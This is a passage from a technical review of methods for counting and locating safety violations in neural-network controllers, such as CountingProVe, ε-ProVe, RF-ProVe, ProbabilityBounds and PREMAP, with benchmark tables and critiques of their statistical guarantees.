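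| Inputs | Exact rate | CountingProVe interval | CountingProVe time | Exact counter time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.78% | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min | 234 min |
| 2 | 55.22% | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 min | 196 min |
| 2 | 68.05% | 66.21% to 69.1% | 45 min | 210 min |
| 5 | – | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 min | over 24 h |
| 5 | – | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 min | over 24 h |
| 5 | – | 91.73% to 96.23% | 121 min | over 24 h |
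| 10 | – | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min | over 24 h |

All three intervals that can be checked against an exact rate contain it. In the later paper on ProVe_SLR, Marzari and colleagues tested robot navigation networks with 9 and 13 inputs and found lower bounds 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points below the exact rates, which ranged from 21% to 28%. Using ProVe_SLR to count in the leaf cut the time for a lower bound from 2 to 3.5 hours down to 42 to 90 minutes.

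Marzari and colleagues also varied the settings on the two-input network with a violation rate of 55.22%. The following settings all give at least 99% confidence in each bound.

| β | Runs (t) | Interval | Width in points | Minimum average width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 54.13% to 57.5% | 3.4 | 1.4 | 34 min |
| 0.1 | 70 | 51.36% to 59.17% | 7.8 | 6.7 | 8 min |
| 1.5 | 5 | 19.39% to 84.35% | 65.0 | 64.6 | 32 s |

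With larger β, nearly all of the interval's width comes from the factor 2^(−β), and uneven cuts contribute little. Reducing t weakens the guarantee but hardly changes the interval. With β = 0.02 and 137 runs, the interval was 3.5 points wide and took 14 minutes to compute. Marzari and colleagues give the confidence as 85%, but the union bound guarantees only 70% for both bounds together.

More sample points usually make the cuts more even. Increasing m from 500,000 to 1.5 million narrowed the interval from 13.8 to 3.4 points, and increasing it to five million narrowed it to 2.2, though the time rose from 13 minutes to an hour. A finer grid also narrowed the interval when Marzari and colleagues tested ACAS Xu. Rounding inputs to one decimal place gave an average width of 65 points, presumably because such a coarse grid leaves few places to cut. Three decimal places gave 2.8 points and five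 gave 2.2.

### What it adds to plain sampling

For rates like those in the table, the answer is very little. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 8,500 random draws give an interval 3.4 percentage points wide with 98.4% confidence, for any number of inputs. CountingProVe needs 1.5 million unsafe points to place its first cut. With 17 cuts in each of 350 runs, the algorithm as written requires about nine billion unsafe points for the lower bound alone. On a two-input network with a grid step of 0.001, the first cut takes more network evaluations than checking all 1,002,001 grid points.

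Even with the exact count, the guarantee is only probabilistic, as it is for plain sampling. After 17 even cuts, each leaf contains about 1/131,000 of the unsafe inputs, so 350 leaves together contain at most 0.3% of them. The rest of the estimate depends on the coin tosses.

In the ProVe_SLR paper, Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that sampling methods are orders of magnitude faster, but describe their bounds as slightly less precise. Plain sampling with a large sample is not less precise, since a million draws give an interval only about 0.3 percentage points wide at the same confidence.

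### When violations are rare

Marzari and colleagues' stronger argument for CountingProVe is that sampling can miss very small violation rates. Their example is the three-input network on which sampling a million random points found none of the violations. But they ran the exact counter on this network, not CountingProVe, so the example provides no evidence of how CountingProVe performs.

CountingProVe also relies on random draws to find unsafe points. In the example network with the constant 0.99, the violation rate is 0.00375%, so 1.5 million draws contain about 56 unsafe points. That is enough to place a rough median, but it is already enough to estimate the violation rate with a typical error of 13%. When the draws contain no unsafe points, the algorithm cuts at random.

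Suppose it makes 12 midpoint cuts, alternating between the two inputs. This divides the square into 4,096 leaves, and all the unsafe inputs lie in the top-right leaf. A run that ends there returns about 15%, and every other run returns zero. The average is correct, but the minimum of 350 runs is zero unless they all end in that leaf. Gomes and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they chose variables at random. In 1,800 runs on one formula, two estimates were more than 100 times the true count, and the average of the runs before each of them was too low.

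The upper bound is no better for rare violations. If the whole region is safe and every cut is even, each run returns a safe rate of 2^(−β), which is 98.6% for β = 0.02. After 350 runs, we can conclude that at least 98.6% of the region is safe, with a failure probability of 2^(−7). The zero-failure test of the previous section gives the same safe rate and failure probability after 350 safe draws. The two methods match for any β, because with R = 2^(−β) both failure probabilities are Rᵗ after t runs or draws. So each run, with all its cuts and its exact count, contributes as much to the upper bound as a single random draw. Reducing the upper bound to 0.01% at the same failure probability would take about 48,500 runs or draws. In practice the cuts are uneven, and for an ACAS Xu rule that holds everywhere, Marzari and colleagues report upper bounds between 2.3% and 2.9%.

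SampleCount can handle rare solutions because it uses a solver to search for them. The circuit formula's solutions are a tiny fraction of all assignments, but the solver found enough of them to guide the choice of variables. CountingProVe could do something similar, for example by collecting counterexamples from a verifier or an adversarial attack, since the proof allows samples of any quality. It would still depend on the search succeeding, and SampleCount returned no bound in 12 hours on one formula whose solutions were hard to find.

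Davide Corsi and Alessandro Farinelli, two of CountingProVe's creators, later described this limitation with colleagues in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir et al., 2024). They report that the method works well when the unsafe region is large but gives poor estimates for violation rates of about 1% or less. They use it for a first estimate and, if the result is below 1%, repeat the analysis with ProVe or a complete verifier.

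## Finding safe and unsafe regions by sampling

CountingProVe uses random samples to decide where to cut the region, but it returns only bounds on the violation rate. Two later methods from the same research group, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, use samples to find the safe or unsafe inputs and return them as a list of boxes. PREMAP's polytopes contain only inputs with the claimed label, whereas a small share of the inputs in each of these boxes may have the wrong label. Both methods come with guarantees about *purity*, the share of the returned boxes that has the claimed label, and *coverage*, the share of the true safe or unsafe set that the boxes contain. The purity guarantees have gaps that a few more samples would close. The coverage guarantees depend on conditions that the published experiments do not meet.

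### How ε-ProVe works

Marzari and colleagues introduced ε-ProVe in their paper on enumeration. It follows the same plan as the exact splitting counter, with random samples in place of the verifier. Starting with the whole region, it treats each box as follows:

1. Draw n random inputs from the box and run the network on them.
2. If every output is at least 0, call the box safe. If every output is below 0, call it unsafe.
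3. Otherwise, cut the box in two and examine both parts. If the box has already reached the smallest allowed size, with sides of length ε, leave it out of the result.

In the example network, the exact counter examined 25 boxes before it reached squares of side 1/8. Each box with both safe and unsafe inputs had at least 12.5% of each, so 3,500 random inputs from it would almost certainly include both. ε-ProVe would therefore return the same result: six safe boxes that fill 76.6% of the square and four unsafe boxes that fill 18.8%. It would run the network 87,500 times and need no verifier.

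Rare violations are easier to miss. If the constant in the example network is 0.99, ε-ProVe usually stops after one box and reports that the entire square is safe. This report is consistent with a guarantee of 99.5% purity, but a user could easily mistake it for a proof that the square contains no unsafe inputs.

### How many samples each box needs

By the zero-failure bound, a box with a safe rate below R passes as safe with probability at most Rⁿ. If ε-ProVe returns m boxes, each with its own independent sample, the theorem puts the probability that all of them are at least R safe at (1 − Rⁿ)ᵐ or more. Setting this equal to the required confidence α gives

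n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R

With R = 99.5%, α = 99.9% and m = 10,000, this is 16.118/0.0050125, or 3,216 samples per box. Marzari and colleagues report 3,250 and use 3,500 in their experiments, which is enough for about 41,600 boxes. A single box on its own would need 1,379 samples, so allowing for 10,000 boxes multiplies the number of samples per box by only 2.3.

However, m should count every box that ε-ProVe examines, not just those it returns, because each one is another chance for an impure box to pass. Suppose it examines 10,000 boxes, all slightly less than 99.5% safe, and takes 1,838 samples from each. By the formula, that many samples is enough for up to ten returned boxes. Each box passes with probability 1 in 10,000, so on average one passes. The chance of returning at least one impure box is then about 63%, compared with the theorem's limit of 0.1%.

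The correction requires few additional samples. Marzari and colleagues allowed at most 18 cuts in a row, so the full tree of cuts contains at most 524,287 boxes. Correcting for all of them takes 4,006 samples per box. The correction is valid even though earlier samples determine where later boxes lie, because ε-ProVe draws new samples for each box. For networks with two inputs, 3,500 samples per box are probably enough already, since the boundary should pass through only about a thousand of the smallest boxes.

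### Why the coverage guarantee rarely applies

The coverage part of the theorem assumes that the safe set divides exactly into boxes whose sides are all at least kε long, where k is at least 3. For a network with d inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it promises that the returned boxes cover at least

((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

of the safe set, with high probability. To see why, lay a grid of cells with side ε over the region. Each side of a safe box may cut through a cell at either end, and the formula allows for this loss. ε-ProVe returns every cell that is wholly safe, unless it has already thrown the cell away as part of a larger box in which every sample was unsafe.

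The theorem makes that mistake unlikely by requiring 1 − R to be smaller than εᵈ. A safe cell fills at least εᵈ of any box that contains it, so this condition keeps the probability that all n samples miss it below Rⁿ. But εᵈ shrinks rapidly as the number of inputs d grows. The table shows the theorem's guarantees at R = 99.5% in the best case, where the safe set fills the whole region.

| Inputs | ε must exceed | Largest possible k | Guaranteed coverage |
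|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.071 | 14 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.171 | 5 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.266 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.347 | 2 | none |

A finer grid requires a higher R, and therefore more samples. With five inputs and ε = 0.1, R must exceed 99.999%, which takes about 1.6 million samples per box if there are 10,000 boxes. Even then, the theorem can guarantee no more than 33% coverage.

The assumption about the shape of the safe set is also restrictive, and the sloping edge in the example network violates it. But the proof supports the more useful claim that the returned boxes contain every wholly safe grid cell. With ε = 1/8, the 49 such cells make up 97% of the safe set. With ε = 1/16, the condition fails because ε² is 0.39%, less than the required 0.5%.

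In general, the condition at R = 99.5% allows no more than seven halvings of the region, while the experiments allowed 18 cuts. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the high coverage that Marzari and colleagues report, even for networks with two inputs. The evidence for the high coverage comes from comparing the results with exact counts or large random samples.

### What ε-ProVe found

Marzari and colleagues tested the three two-input networks from their first paper and three robot navigation networks with 22 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. The navigation property required the robot not to choose an unsafe action in a given situation, such as when an obstacle was straight ahead. The reference rates come from exact counting for the two-input networks and from a million random samples for the navigation networks.

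| Inputs | Safe boxes | Share returned as safe | Reference safe rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.10% | 0.4 s |
| 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% | 0.3 s |
| 2 | 252 | 31.07% | 31.72% | 0.3 s |
| 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
| 22 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |
| 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% | 75.5 s |

For the two-input networks, the exact safe rates and the violation rates in the earlier paper add up to slightly less than 100%, so ε-ProVe may have missed up to 0.3 percentage points more than the table suggests. For the network with a single box, a conventional verifier confirmed that there were no violations.

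The boxes cover about 95% of the safe inputs of the other two navigation networks, which is surprisingly high for networks with 22 input variables. Each box is made with at most 18 cuts in a row, so at least four variables keep their full range. The result suggests that only a few variables matter much for this property. A network whose decision depended on all 22 would probably be much harder to cover.

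The choice of cuts strongly affects the length of the list. The best of five rules was to look for the cut that best separates the safe samples from the unsafe ones. On the first two-input network, this rule produced 355 boxes, compared with 731 for cutting the longest side at the median of the safe samples and 2,319 for choosing the side at random. All three covered nearly the same area. On the last navigation network, the random rules took more than five minutes.

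Placing a cut based on samples can leave a thin strip of unsafe inputs on the side that should be safe. Suppose the rule cuts the example network's square at the lowest x₂ value among the unsafe samples. With 3,500 samples, the cut is typically about 0.0008 above the true edge at 0.625. The box below the cut then contains a strip of unsafe inputs that fills about 0.05% of it. When ε-ProVe draws new samples from this box, nearly 40% of the time none of them land in the strip, and ε-ProVe accepts the box as safe.

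Marzari and colleagues ran the exact counter ProVe on all 252 safe boxes from the third network and found impurities of about this size. Only two boxes contained unsafe inputs, with violation rates of 0.031% and 0.0488%. The appendix compares these rates with a limit of 0.05%, but this is a misprint, because R = 99.5% allows 0.5%. Both boxes pass under either limit. The impurity in this run was far below 0.5%, but a single run can't confirm that at most one run in a thousand fails.

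The second of these boxes fills less than one ten-millionth of the square, about a fiftieth of the area that 18 halvings would leave. The cuts were therefore very uneven, whereas the coverage theorem assumes that every cut leaves each part with at least a fixed fraction of the box.

### RF-ProVe

All of ε-ProVe's boxes come from one tree of cuts, so a poor early cut can permanently divide a large safe area. The resulting list of boxes can be too long to interpret or even to fit in memory. RF-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues published in March 2026, builds many small trees instead and takes the best boxes from each.

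A *decision tree* sorts inputs by a sequence of cuts, each along one input, so every endpoint of the tree (a *leaf*) is a box. A *random forest* is a collection of such trees that differ because each one learns from a different random resample of the data. Forests normally classify an input by a vote among the trees, but RF-ProVe uses only the boxes:

1. Draw 20,000 random inputs from the region and label them by running the network.
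2. Train many trees on these points, with at most five cuts in a row.
3. From each tree, take the leaves in which every training point has the target label, such as "unsafe".
4. Accept a leaf immediately if it contains at least n = ln δ/ln R training points. Otherwise, draw n new inputs from it, and accept it only if all of them have the target label.
5. Remove duplicate boxes and those that lie wholly inside another box, estimate the coverage from new random inputs, and stop once it reaches the target.

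With R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, n is again 1,379. RF-ProVe discards a leaf that fails the test instead of splitting it, and relies on later trees to cover the same area.

Marzari and colleagues also ran RF-ProVe without the new samples in step 4 to see whether those samples were necessary. They used the pole-balancing, lunar landing and aircraft formation networks on which *PREMAP* was tested. The error in the table is the share of the returned volume with the wrong label.

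| Task | New samples | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | No | 19 | 75.5% | 0.39% | 2.6 s |
| Pole balancing | Yes | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar landing | No | 190 | 76.3% | 3.54% | 20 s |
| Lunar landing | Yes | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Aircraft formation | No | 308 | 90.3% | 3.43% | 39 s |
| Aircraft formation | Yes | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

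On the two tasks with eight inputs, the new samples cut the error more than tenfold. They also shortened the lists, presumably by removing many small boxes that had looked pure only because they contained few training points. The paper reports a tenfold improvement on every task, but on pole balancing, which has four inputs, the error was already below the 0.5% limit without the new samples.

RF-ProVe has a coverage theorem too, with the same factor ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ. The theorem requires more than n/ξᵈ training points, where ξ = 2⁻⁵ = 1/32 for trees with five cuts in a row. That is 1.4 million points for two inputs and 1.4 billion for four. The experiments used 20,000, too few even for a network with one input, so the coverage figures in the table are sampling estimates. They are probably also slightly too high, because RF-ProVe re-estimates coverage as it adds trees and stops the first time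 the estimate reaches the target.

An appendix reports a test on synthetic data with 2 to 30 inputs and an allowed error of up to 5%. Coverage stayed above 75%, and the number of boxes grew slowly. But each box is a leaf at most five cuts deep, so it can restrict at most five inputs. With 30 inputs, every box leaves at least 25 free, so the result depends on what the network computes.

Suppose the target set contains all inputs whose average is below 0.5, which is half of the region. Even if five of the 30 inputs are exactly 0, the average still exceeds 0.5 about 4% of the time, so no box with five cuts can be 99.5% pure. RF-ProVe would therefore find almost nothing, although a single linear inequality describes the whole set.

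### Gaps in RF-ProVe's purity guarantee

In step 4, a leaf with enough training points passes without new samples. The zero-failure bound does not justify this, because it applies only to a box chosen before anyone sees the samples. Here, the leaf was selected because its training points all had the target label.

Suppose, for example, that 0.5% of the region has the wrong label, spread evenly in tiny patches, so that any large box also has about 0.5% wrong labels. A box chosen in advance that holds 1,379 training points then has a 0.1% chance of containing no wrong labels. But if 20,000 training points are sorted along one input, the chance of finding a run of at least 1,379 with no wrong labels is about 9%. With eight inputs to choose from, the chance of finding such a run along at least one of them is about 50%. A tree that makes five cuts in a row has many more ways to find a box that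 looks pure.

This shortcut applies only to leaves with at least 7% of the training points, but these boxes probably contribute most to the coverage. Drawing new samples for them as well would close the gap, but would require 1,379 network runs per box.

RF-ProVe uses δ = 0.1% for each box and does not correct for the number of boxes, although the problem it is meant to solve requires the whole list to meet the guarantee with 99.9% confidence. Marzari and colleagues discuss forests with up to 32,000 candidate boxes. If all of them were slightly too impure, about 32 would pass. Correcting for 32,000 tests would take 3,448 samples per box.

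The last gap is that the proof assumes the boxes do not overlap, although RF-ProVe's boxes can. It adds up the volumes of the correctly labelled parts of all the boxes and treats the total as the volume that the boxes cover together. For example, if two boxes of volume 1 share 99.5% of their volume and the remaining 0.5% of each has the wrong label, each box is 99.5% pure. Together, they cover a volume of 1.005, of which 0.01 is wrong, so their combined impurity is almost 1%.

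More boxes can make this worse. With eight inputs, 16 boxes can share a core and each extend it in a different direction. If the core is entirely correct and the extensions are entirely wrong, the union of the boxes is 7.4% impure, even though each box meets the 0.5% limit.

The measured errors of about 0.3% suggest that nothing like this happened in the experiments. A final test of the whole list could check this directly by drawing new inputs from the region after the list is fixed, keeping those that lie in at least one box, and running the network on them. This treats the list as a single region, so overlaps, the number of boxes, and the way RF-ProVe chose them no longer matter. If the true error is 0.3%, a test that allows no wrong labels would almost always fail. But about 20,000 samples, with a limit on wrong labels set beforehand, would usually be enough to show with 99.9% confidence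 that the error is below 0.5%. Such a test certifies only the list as a whole, so an individual box could still be much less pure.

### Successors and alternatives

A verifier can replace the second round of sampling, as CROWN does in the regression-tree tool by Li and colleagues. This removes the impurity and the need to correct for multiple tests, but CROWN may fail to decide a pure box.

PT-LiRPA, by Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, instead uses sampling to improve bound propagation. It estimates the input ranges of the hidden ReLUs from samples, which gives much tighter bounds on the output with little extra computation. These bounds are sound only with a certain probability.

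*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, October 2026) uses a forest method like RF-ProVe to help train a small network that marks out the states from which a controller can keep a system safe. During training, the forest finds boxes of states where the network is wrong, and the program draws training examples from them. It checks each example before using it, so an impure box wastes some samples but cannot introduce a false example. A formal verifier makes the final decision on the trained network.

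Knowing the location of the violations clearly helped on a robot arm with six inputs. Training with boxes produced a verified network after about 2,100 steps on average, while training with violations found by uniform sampling had not produced one after 5,000. The boxes helped less on pole balancing. Training with them took about a quarter of the time needed with examples from a standard adversarial attack, but the verified region was no larger. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the poor fit between boxes and the curved boundary in this task, and suggest using tilted boxes or general polyhedra instead.

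They also say that earlier probabilistic methods return regions that lie *wholly* inside the true set with the stated confidence. Neither ε-ProVe nor RF-ProVe guarantees this, and no finite number of samples could. Their own method doesn't need this guarantee, because of the individual checks.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, which returns a violation rate but no boxes. A recurrent network has an internal memory, and many memory states can never occur in use. RNN-ProVe trains a classifier to recognise the states that can occur, samples random states, and reports the violation rate among those the classifier accepts. In a small navigation task, the rate was 23.9% without the classifier and 1.4% with it, the same as the rate from a much slower baseline method.

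The error guarantee adds the classifier's error rate to the sampling error. This sum can understate the possible error when the classifier accepts few states. In the largest navigation task, the classifier was wrong on 1.64% of its validation examples and accepted 12.7% of the random states. If it wrongly accepted 1.64% of the random states, these would make up about 13% of all accepted states. The true violation rate could then differ from the reported 0.79% by much more than the stated margin of 2.61 percentage points.

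A more radical alternative is to choose a network whose preimages are easy to describe. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, list RF-ProVe among several methods that recover preimages only after training, and criticise the whole group for high computational cost. (RF-ProVe's slowest task in the table above took about a minute.) Their own model, TRIO, has the form

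F(x) = minᵣ [βᵣ + φᵣ(dᵣ(x))]

Here dᵣ(x) is the distance from x to a learned centre, stretched differently in different directions. The function φᵣ is strictly increasing and can be a neural network, and βᵣ is a constant. The output is at most g exactly when dᵣ(x) is at most φᵣ⁻¹(g − βᵣ) for some r, so the preimage is a union of ellipsoids. Finding it takes one simple calculation per ellipsoid, without sampling or splitting.

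Hess and Feuerriegel prove that such a model can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but the theorem doesn't bound the number of ellipsoids needed. The preimage is also exact only for the TRIO model. If TRIO approximates an existing network, its ellipsoids can differ from that network's unsafe set wherever the two models disagree, so they cannot replace a check of the original network.

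## What each guarantee costs on the same tasks

Researchers have tried almost every kind of method on property φ2 of the ACAS Xu networks, and they have also tested the methods that return regions on the same four control tasks. In both sets of tests, methods that give up certainty are much faster. A million random samples are enough to estimate one network's violation rate to within about 0.02 percentage points in under a second, while an exact counter had returned no answer for the same network after a day.

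### Five answers for one network

The table shows what each method found for φ2 on the ACAS Xu network numbered 2.1.

| Method | Violation rate | Guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact splitting | No result | Certain | Over 24 h |
| CountingProVe | 0.45% to 5.01% | 98.4% confidence | 246 min |
| ProbabilityBounds | 0.17% to 2.07% | Certain | 60 s |
| ε-ProVe | At most 3.0%, with 2,462 safe boxes | 99.9% confidence | 27 s |
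| Random sampling | 0.73% to 0.77% | 99% confidence | 0.6 s |

The figures come from three computers. Marzari and colleagues used a desktop with a graphics card to run the exact counter and CountingProVe for the paper that named #DNN-Verification, and a machine with an Apple M2 chip to run ε-ProVe and the random samples for the enumeration paper. Boetius and colleagues ran ProbabilityBounds on their old four-core desktop. They also ran ε-ProVe there, which gives a rough idea of how much the hardware matters. On most networks, ε-ProVe took between 1.2 and 6 times as long on the old desktop as on the M2, so differences of that size between rows mean little. The gap between 0.6 seconds and 246 minutes is much larger, a factor of about 25,000.

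The sampling interval is the exact binomial interval for a million samples of which 99.25% were safe.

ε-ProVe's boxes fill 97.47% of the region, and its guarantee allows up to 0.5% of each box to be unsafe. At least 97.0% of the region is therefore safe, which gives the upper bound of 3.0%. The enumeration paper describes the result as 1.81% below the sampled safe rate, which sounds close. But most of the region is safe, so a small error in the safe rate is a large error in the violation rate. The bound of 3.0% is four times the sampled rate of 0.75%.

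CountingProVe does worst of the methods that finished. It took about four hours on each of five φ2 networks. After one minute, ProbabilityBounds had computed intervals that are certain to hold, and they were narrower than CountingProVe's on three of the networks and slightly wider on the other two.

The choice of method depends on how tight a bound is needed. ProbabilityBounds shows with certainty, in at most a minute, that the violation rate of network 2.1 is below 2.5%. Of the methods in the table, only sampling shows that the rate is below 1%.

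### Certain bounds compared with an exact count

ProVe_SLR, the exact counter that runs on a graphics processor, has no published result for network 2.1, but it finished on three other φ2 networks. Boetius and colleagues took its times from the original paper, where it ran on a recent processor and graphics card. The last column comes from the million random samples in the enumeration paper.

| Network | ProVe_SLR | ProVe_SLR time | ProbabilityBounds, 10 s | ProbabilityBounds, 1 h | Sampling |
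|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.44% |
| 4.9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5.8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.26% |

After an hour, the bounds for network 4.9 are 0.21 points apart, the smallest gap of the three. Relative to the violation rate, however, this is the least precise result, because the upper bound is more than three times the lower one. For network 5.8, the upper bound is 1.3 times the lower one.

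The bounds narrow at about the rate the boundary estimate predicts. With five inputs, halving the gap should take 16 times as many boxes, so 60 times as much computation should narrow it by a factor of 60^(1/4), or about 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, the gap narrowed by a factor of 2.7 on network 4.3 and 2.6 on network 5.8, but by a factor of 7 on network 4.9. If this trend continued, the old desktop would need more than a year to make the interval for network 4.3 as narrow as the one from a million samples.

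ProVe_SLR finished that network in under nine hours. It ran on much faster hardware, but it also stops splitting boxes at a minimum size, which may also have helped. That minimum could explain why the exact and sampled rates for network 5.8 differ by 0.06 points, when an estimate from a million random samples should fall within 0.04 points of the true rate 99% of the time. The interval from ProbabilityBounds contains both rates, so it can't be used to tell which is right.

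### Certain bounds compared with sampled boxes

Boetius and colleagues emphasise that on two of these three networks, ProbabilityBounds found a tighter upper bound in 10 seconds than ε-ProVe did in about a minute. This result depends on which run of ε-ProVe they use. In the main comparison, ε-ProVe's bounds are 3.61% for network 4.3 and 4.52% for network 5.8. In the appendix, they are 2.43% and 3.38%, both tighter than the 10-second bounds from ProbabilityBounds.

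The appendix covers all 36 networks to which φ2 applies. On 13 of them, ProbabilityBounds found a smaller upper bound than ε-ProVe did, and in less time. On 20, ε-ProVe's bound was still smaller after ProbabilityBounds had run for a minute.

In these results, ε-ProVe's upper bound is the share of the region outside its safe boxes, which leaves out the 0.5% of each box that may be unsafe. On four networks, ε-ProVe covered the region with a single box, and the appendix gives an upper bound of 0.00%. But φ2 fails on at least 34 of the 36 networks, so at least two of those four have violations. Adding 0.5% to ε-ProVe's bounds would raise the number of networks on which ProbabilityBounds was both faster and tighter from 13 to at least 18.

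### Four control tasks

In the RF-ProVe paper, Marzari and colleagues compared methods that return regions. They used VCAS, the set of aircraft networks with 21 hidden units, and the three control tasks from the *PREMAP* tests. The target coverage was 90% for VCAS and the formation task, and 75% for the other two. Error is the share of the returned volume with the wrong label.

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
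|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Pole balancing | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| Pole balancing | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Pole balancing | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar landing | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
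| Lunar landing | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| Lunar landing | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Aircraft formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Aircraft formation | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Aircraft formation | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe's clearest success is the formation task, where it was the only method to reach the target. PREMAP fell 11 points short after eleven minutes, and ε-ProVe ran out of memory. In Marzari and colleagues' results, ε-ProVe was faster on pole balancing and lunar landing, although they write that RF-ProVe needed less computation time on every task. RF-ProVe's advantage on those two tasks is that it returns fewer boxes. For the lunar lander, it returned 42 and ε-ProVe returned 440.

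The region counts are not quite comparable. The exact method and PREMAP return polytopes, which can have slanted faces, although Marzari and colleagues describe all the methods as returning boxes. On the formation task, the rule has six conditions, so each PREMAP polytope can have six slanted faces in addition to the faces of its box. PREMAP still needed seven times as many regions as RF-ProVe, because it can return only what its linear bounds prove, while RF-ProVe can return a large box without proving anything about the inputs between its samples.

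PREMAP needs many more polytopes to gain a few more points of coverage. In its original tests, which appear to use the same formation task, 677 polytopes were enough for 75% coverage. Here it needed 1,002, nearly 50% more, to reach 78.7%.

The comparison leaves out the faster PREMAP2, so it probably overstates how long it takes to compute certified regions. The exact method's time also matches the one in the original PREMAP tests, so it may have been measured on a different computer.

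### The number of inputs

Methods that split the input region into boxes and must prove something about each box scale worst with the number of network inputs, while plain sampling needs the same number of draws regardless.

Running time depends on how many input variables affect the answer and how finely a method must divide each one. On Boetius and colleagues' census benchmark, going from four facts about a person to seven raised the number of possible inputs from 38,000 to 31 million. PV, the tool built around ProbabilityBounds, took only six times as long (1,314 seconds instead of 219) because it could check large groups of inputs together.

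On the control tasks, the sampling-based methods also took longer when the network had more inputs. The pole-balancing and lunar landing networks have the same hidden layers, but the lunar landing network has twice as many inputs. PREMAP took 2.6 times as long on it, ε-ProVe 6 times and RF-ProVe 13 times. RF-ProVe needed only twice as many boxes, so most of its extra time probably went on candidate boxes that failed the purity test. The tasks also differ in other ways, so not all of the increase is due to the number of inputs.

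### The size of the network

For sampling methods, a larger network only makes each sample slower to evaluate. For methods based on proofs, it can also loosen the bounds, which then require more splitting. The exact preimage method is affected most, since each additional ReLU can double the number of cases it has to handle.

The lunar landing and formation tasks both have eight inputs, but each hidden layer grows from 64 units in the first to 256 in the second. RF-ProVe took only 12% longer on the formation task, despite a higher coverage target. PREMAP took nearly eight times as long and missed the target. ε-ProVe took 21 times as long even though it also relies on sampling, mainly because its list of boxes grew elevenfold. The target set in the formation task is probably harder to describe with a single tree of cuts, since the larger network cannot directly explain the longer list.

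In the census tests, adding depth or width had little effect on PV, perhaps because neither made the boundary more complicated.

### The shape of the unsafe set

All ACAS Xu networks have the same size and five inputs, so differences between them must come from the weights, the property or the region. Boetius and colleagues tried two other properties that they expected to be hard. After an hour, ProbabilityBounds had narrowed the violation rate only to between 0% and 30.5% for φ7 and between 0% and 15.2% for φ8. The region for φ7 is the whole input space, about five thousand times as large as the region for φ2, so it can contain a much longer boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.

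A long boundary increases the computation needed by every method that returns boxes or splits the region into them. For ε-ProVe, the choice of cuts can increase it much further. On network 2.1, cutting along randomly chosen inputs produced between 22,853 and 31,515 safe boxes and took four to five minutes, while the rule that best separates safe and unsafe samples produced 2,462 in 27 seconds. Cutting the longest side at the mean of the safe samples produced 1,613 boxes with almost the same coverage, but took 39 seconds.

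Loose bounds can slow verification even when there is no boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Marzari and colleagues confirmed with VeriNet, a conventional verifier, that network 3.3 satisfies φ2 everywhere. After a minute, ProbabilityBounds had found no violations but still could not rule out a violation rate of 0.84%, because its linear bounds were too loose to prove the remaining boxes safe.

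This may also explain why ProVe_SLR and ε-ProVe are slow on different networks. Of the three networks whose violations ProVe_SLR counted, 4.9 has by far the fewest. ProVe_SLR took more than 12 hours on it, its longest time of the three, while ε-ProVe took only 4.3 seconds, its shortest. When violations are rare, 3,500 samples from a large box often contain none, so ε-ProVe accepts the box. An exact counter still has to find every violation and prove that there are no others.

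### How large a network each method can handle

The largest ordinary networks counted exactly in these experiments are small. ProVe_SLR finished on ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, and on a navigation network with 128 ReLUs and 13 inputs. Binarised networks with 784 inputs can also be counted exactly when only a few pixels can change.

Bounds that are certain to hold can be computed for larger networks, but they are often too wide to be useful. PV handled a layer of 10,000 units in the census tests but solved only 7% of Wang and Tsiotras's problems on colour-photograph classifiers with 3,072 inputs.

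The largest example for certified regions is PREMAP2's traffic-sign network, which has 28,800 ReLUs in its first layer alone, though at most 108 inputs varied. The sampled-box methods have mostly been tested on smaller networks, with up to 22 inputs for ε-ProVe and eight for RF-ProVe, apart from synthetic data with 30 inputs. Marzari and colleagues chose not to test RF-ProVe on images, arguing that compact regions are easier to interpret and act on in control tasks. That is a reasonable argument about usefulness, but it doesn't show whether the method would work on images.

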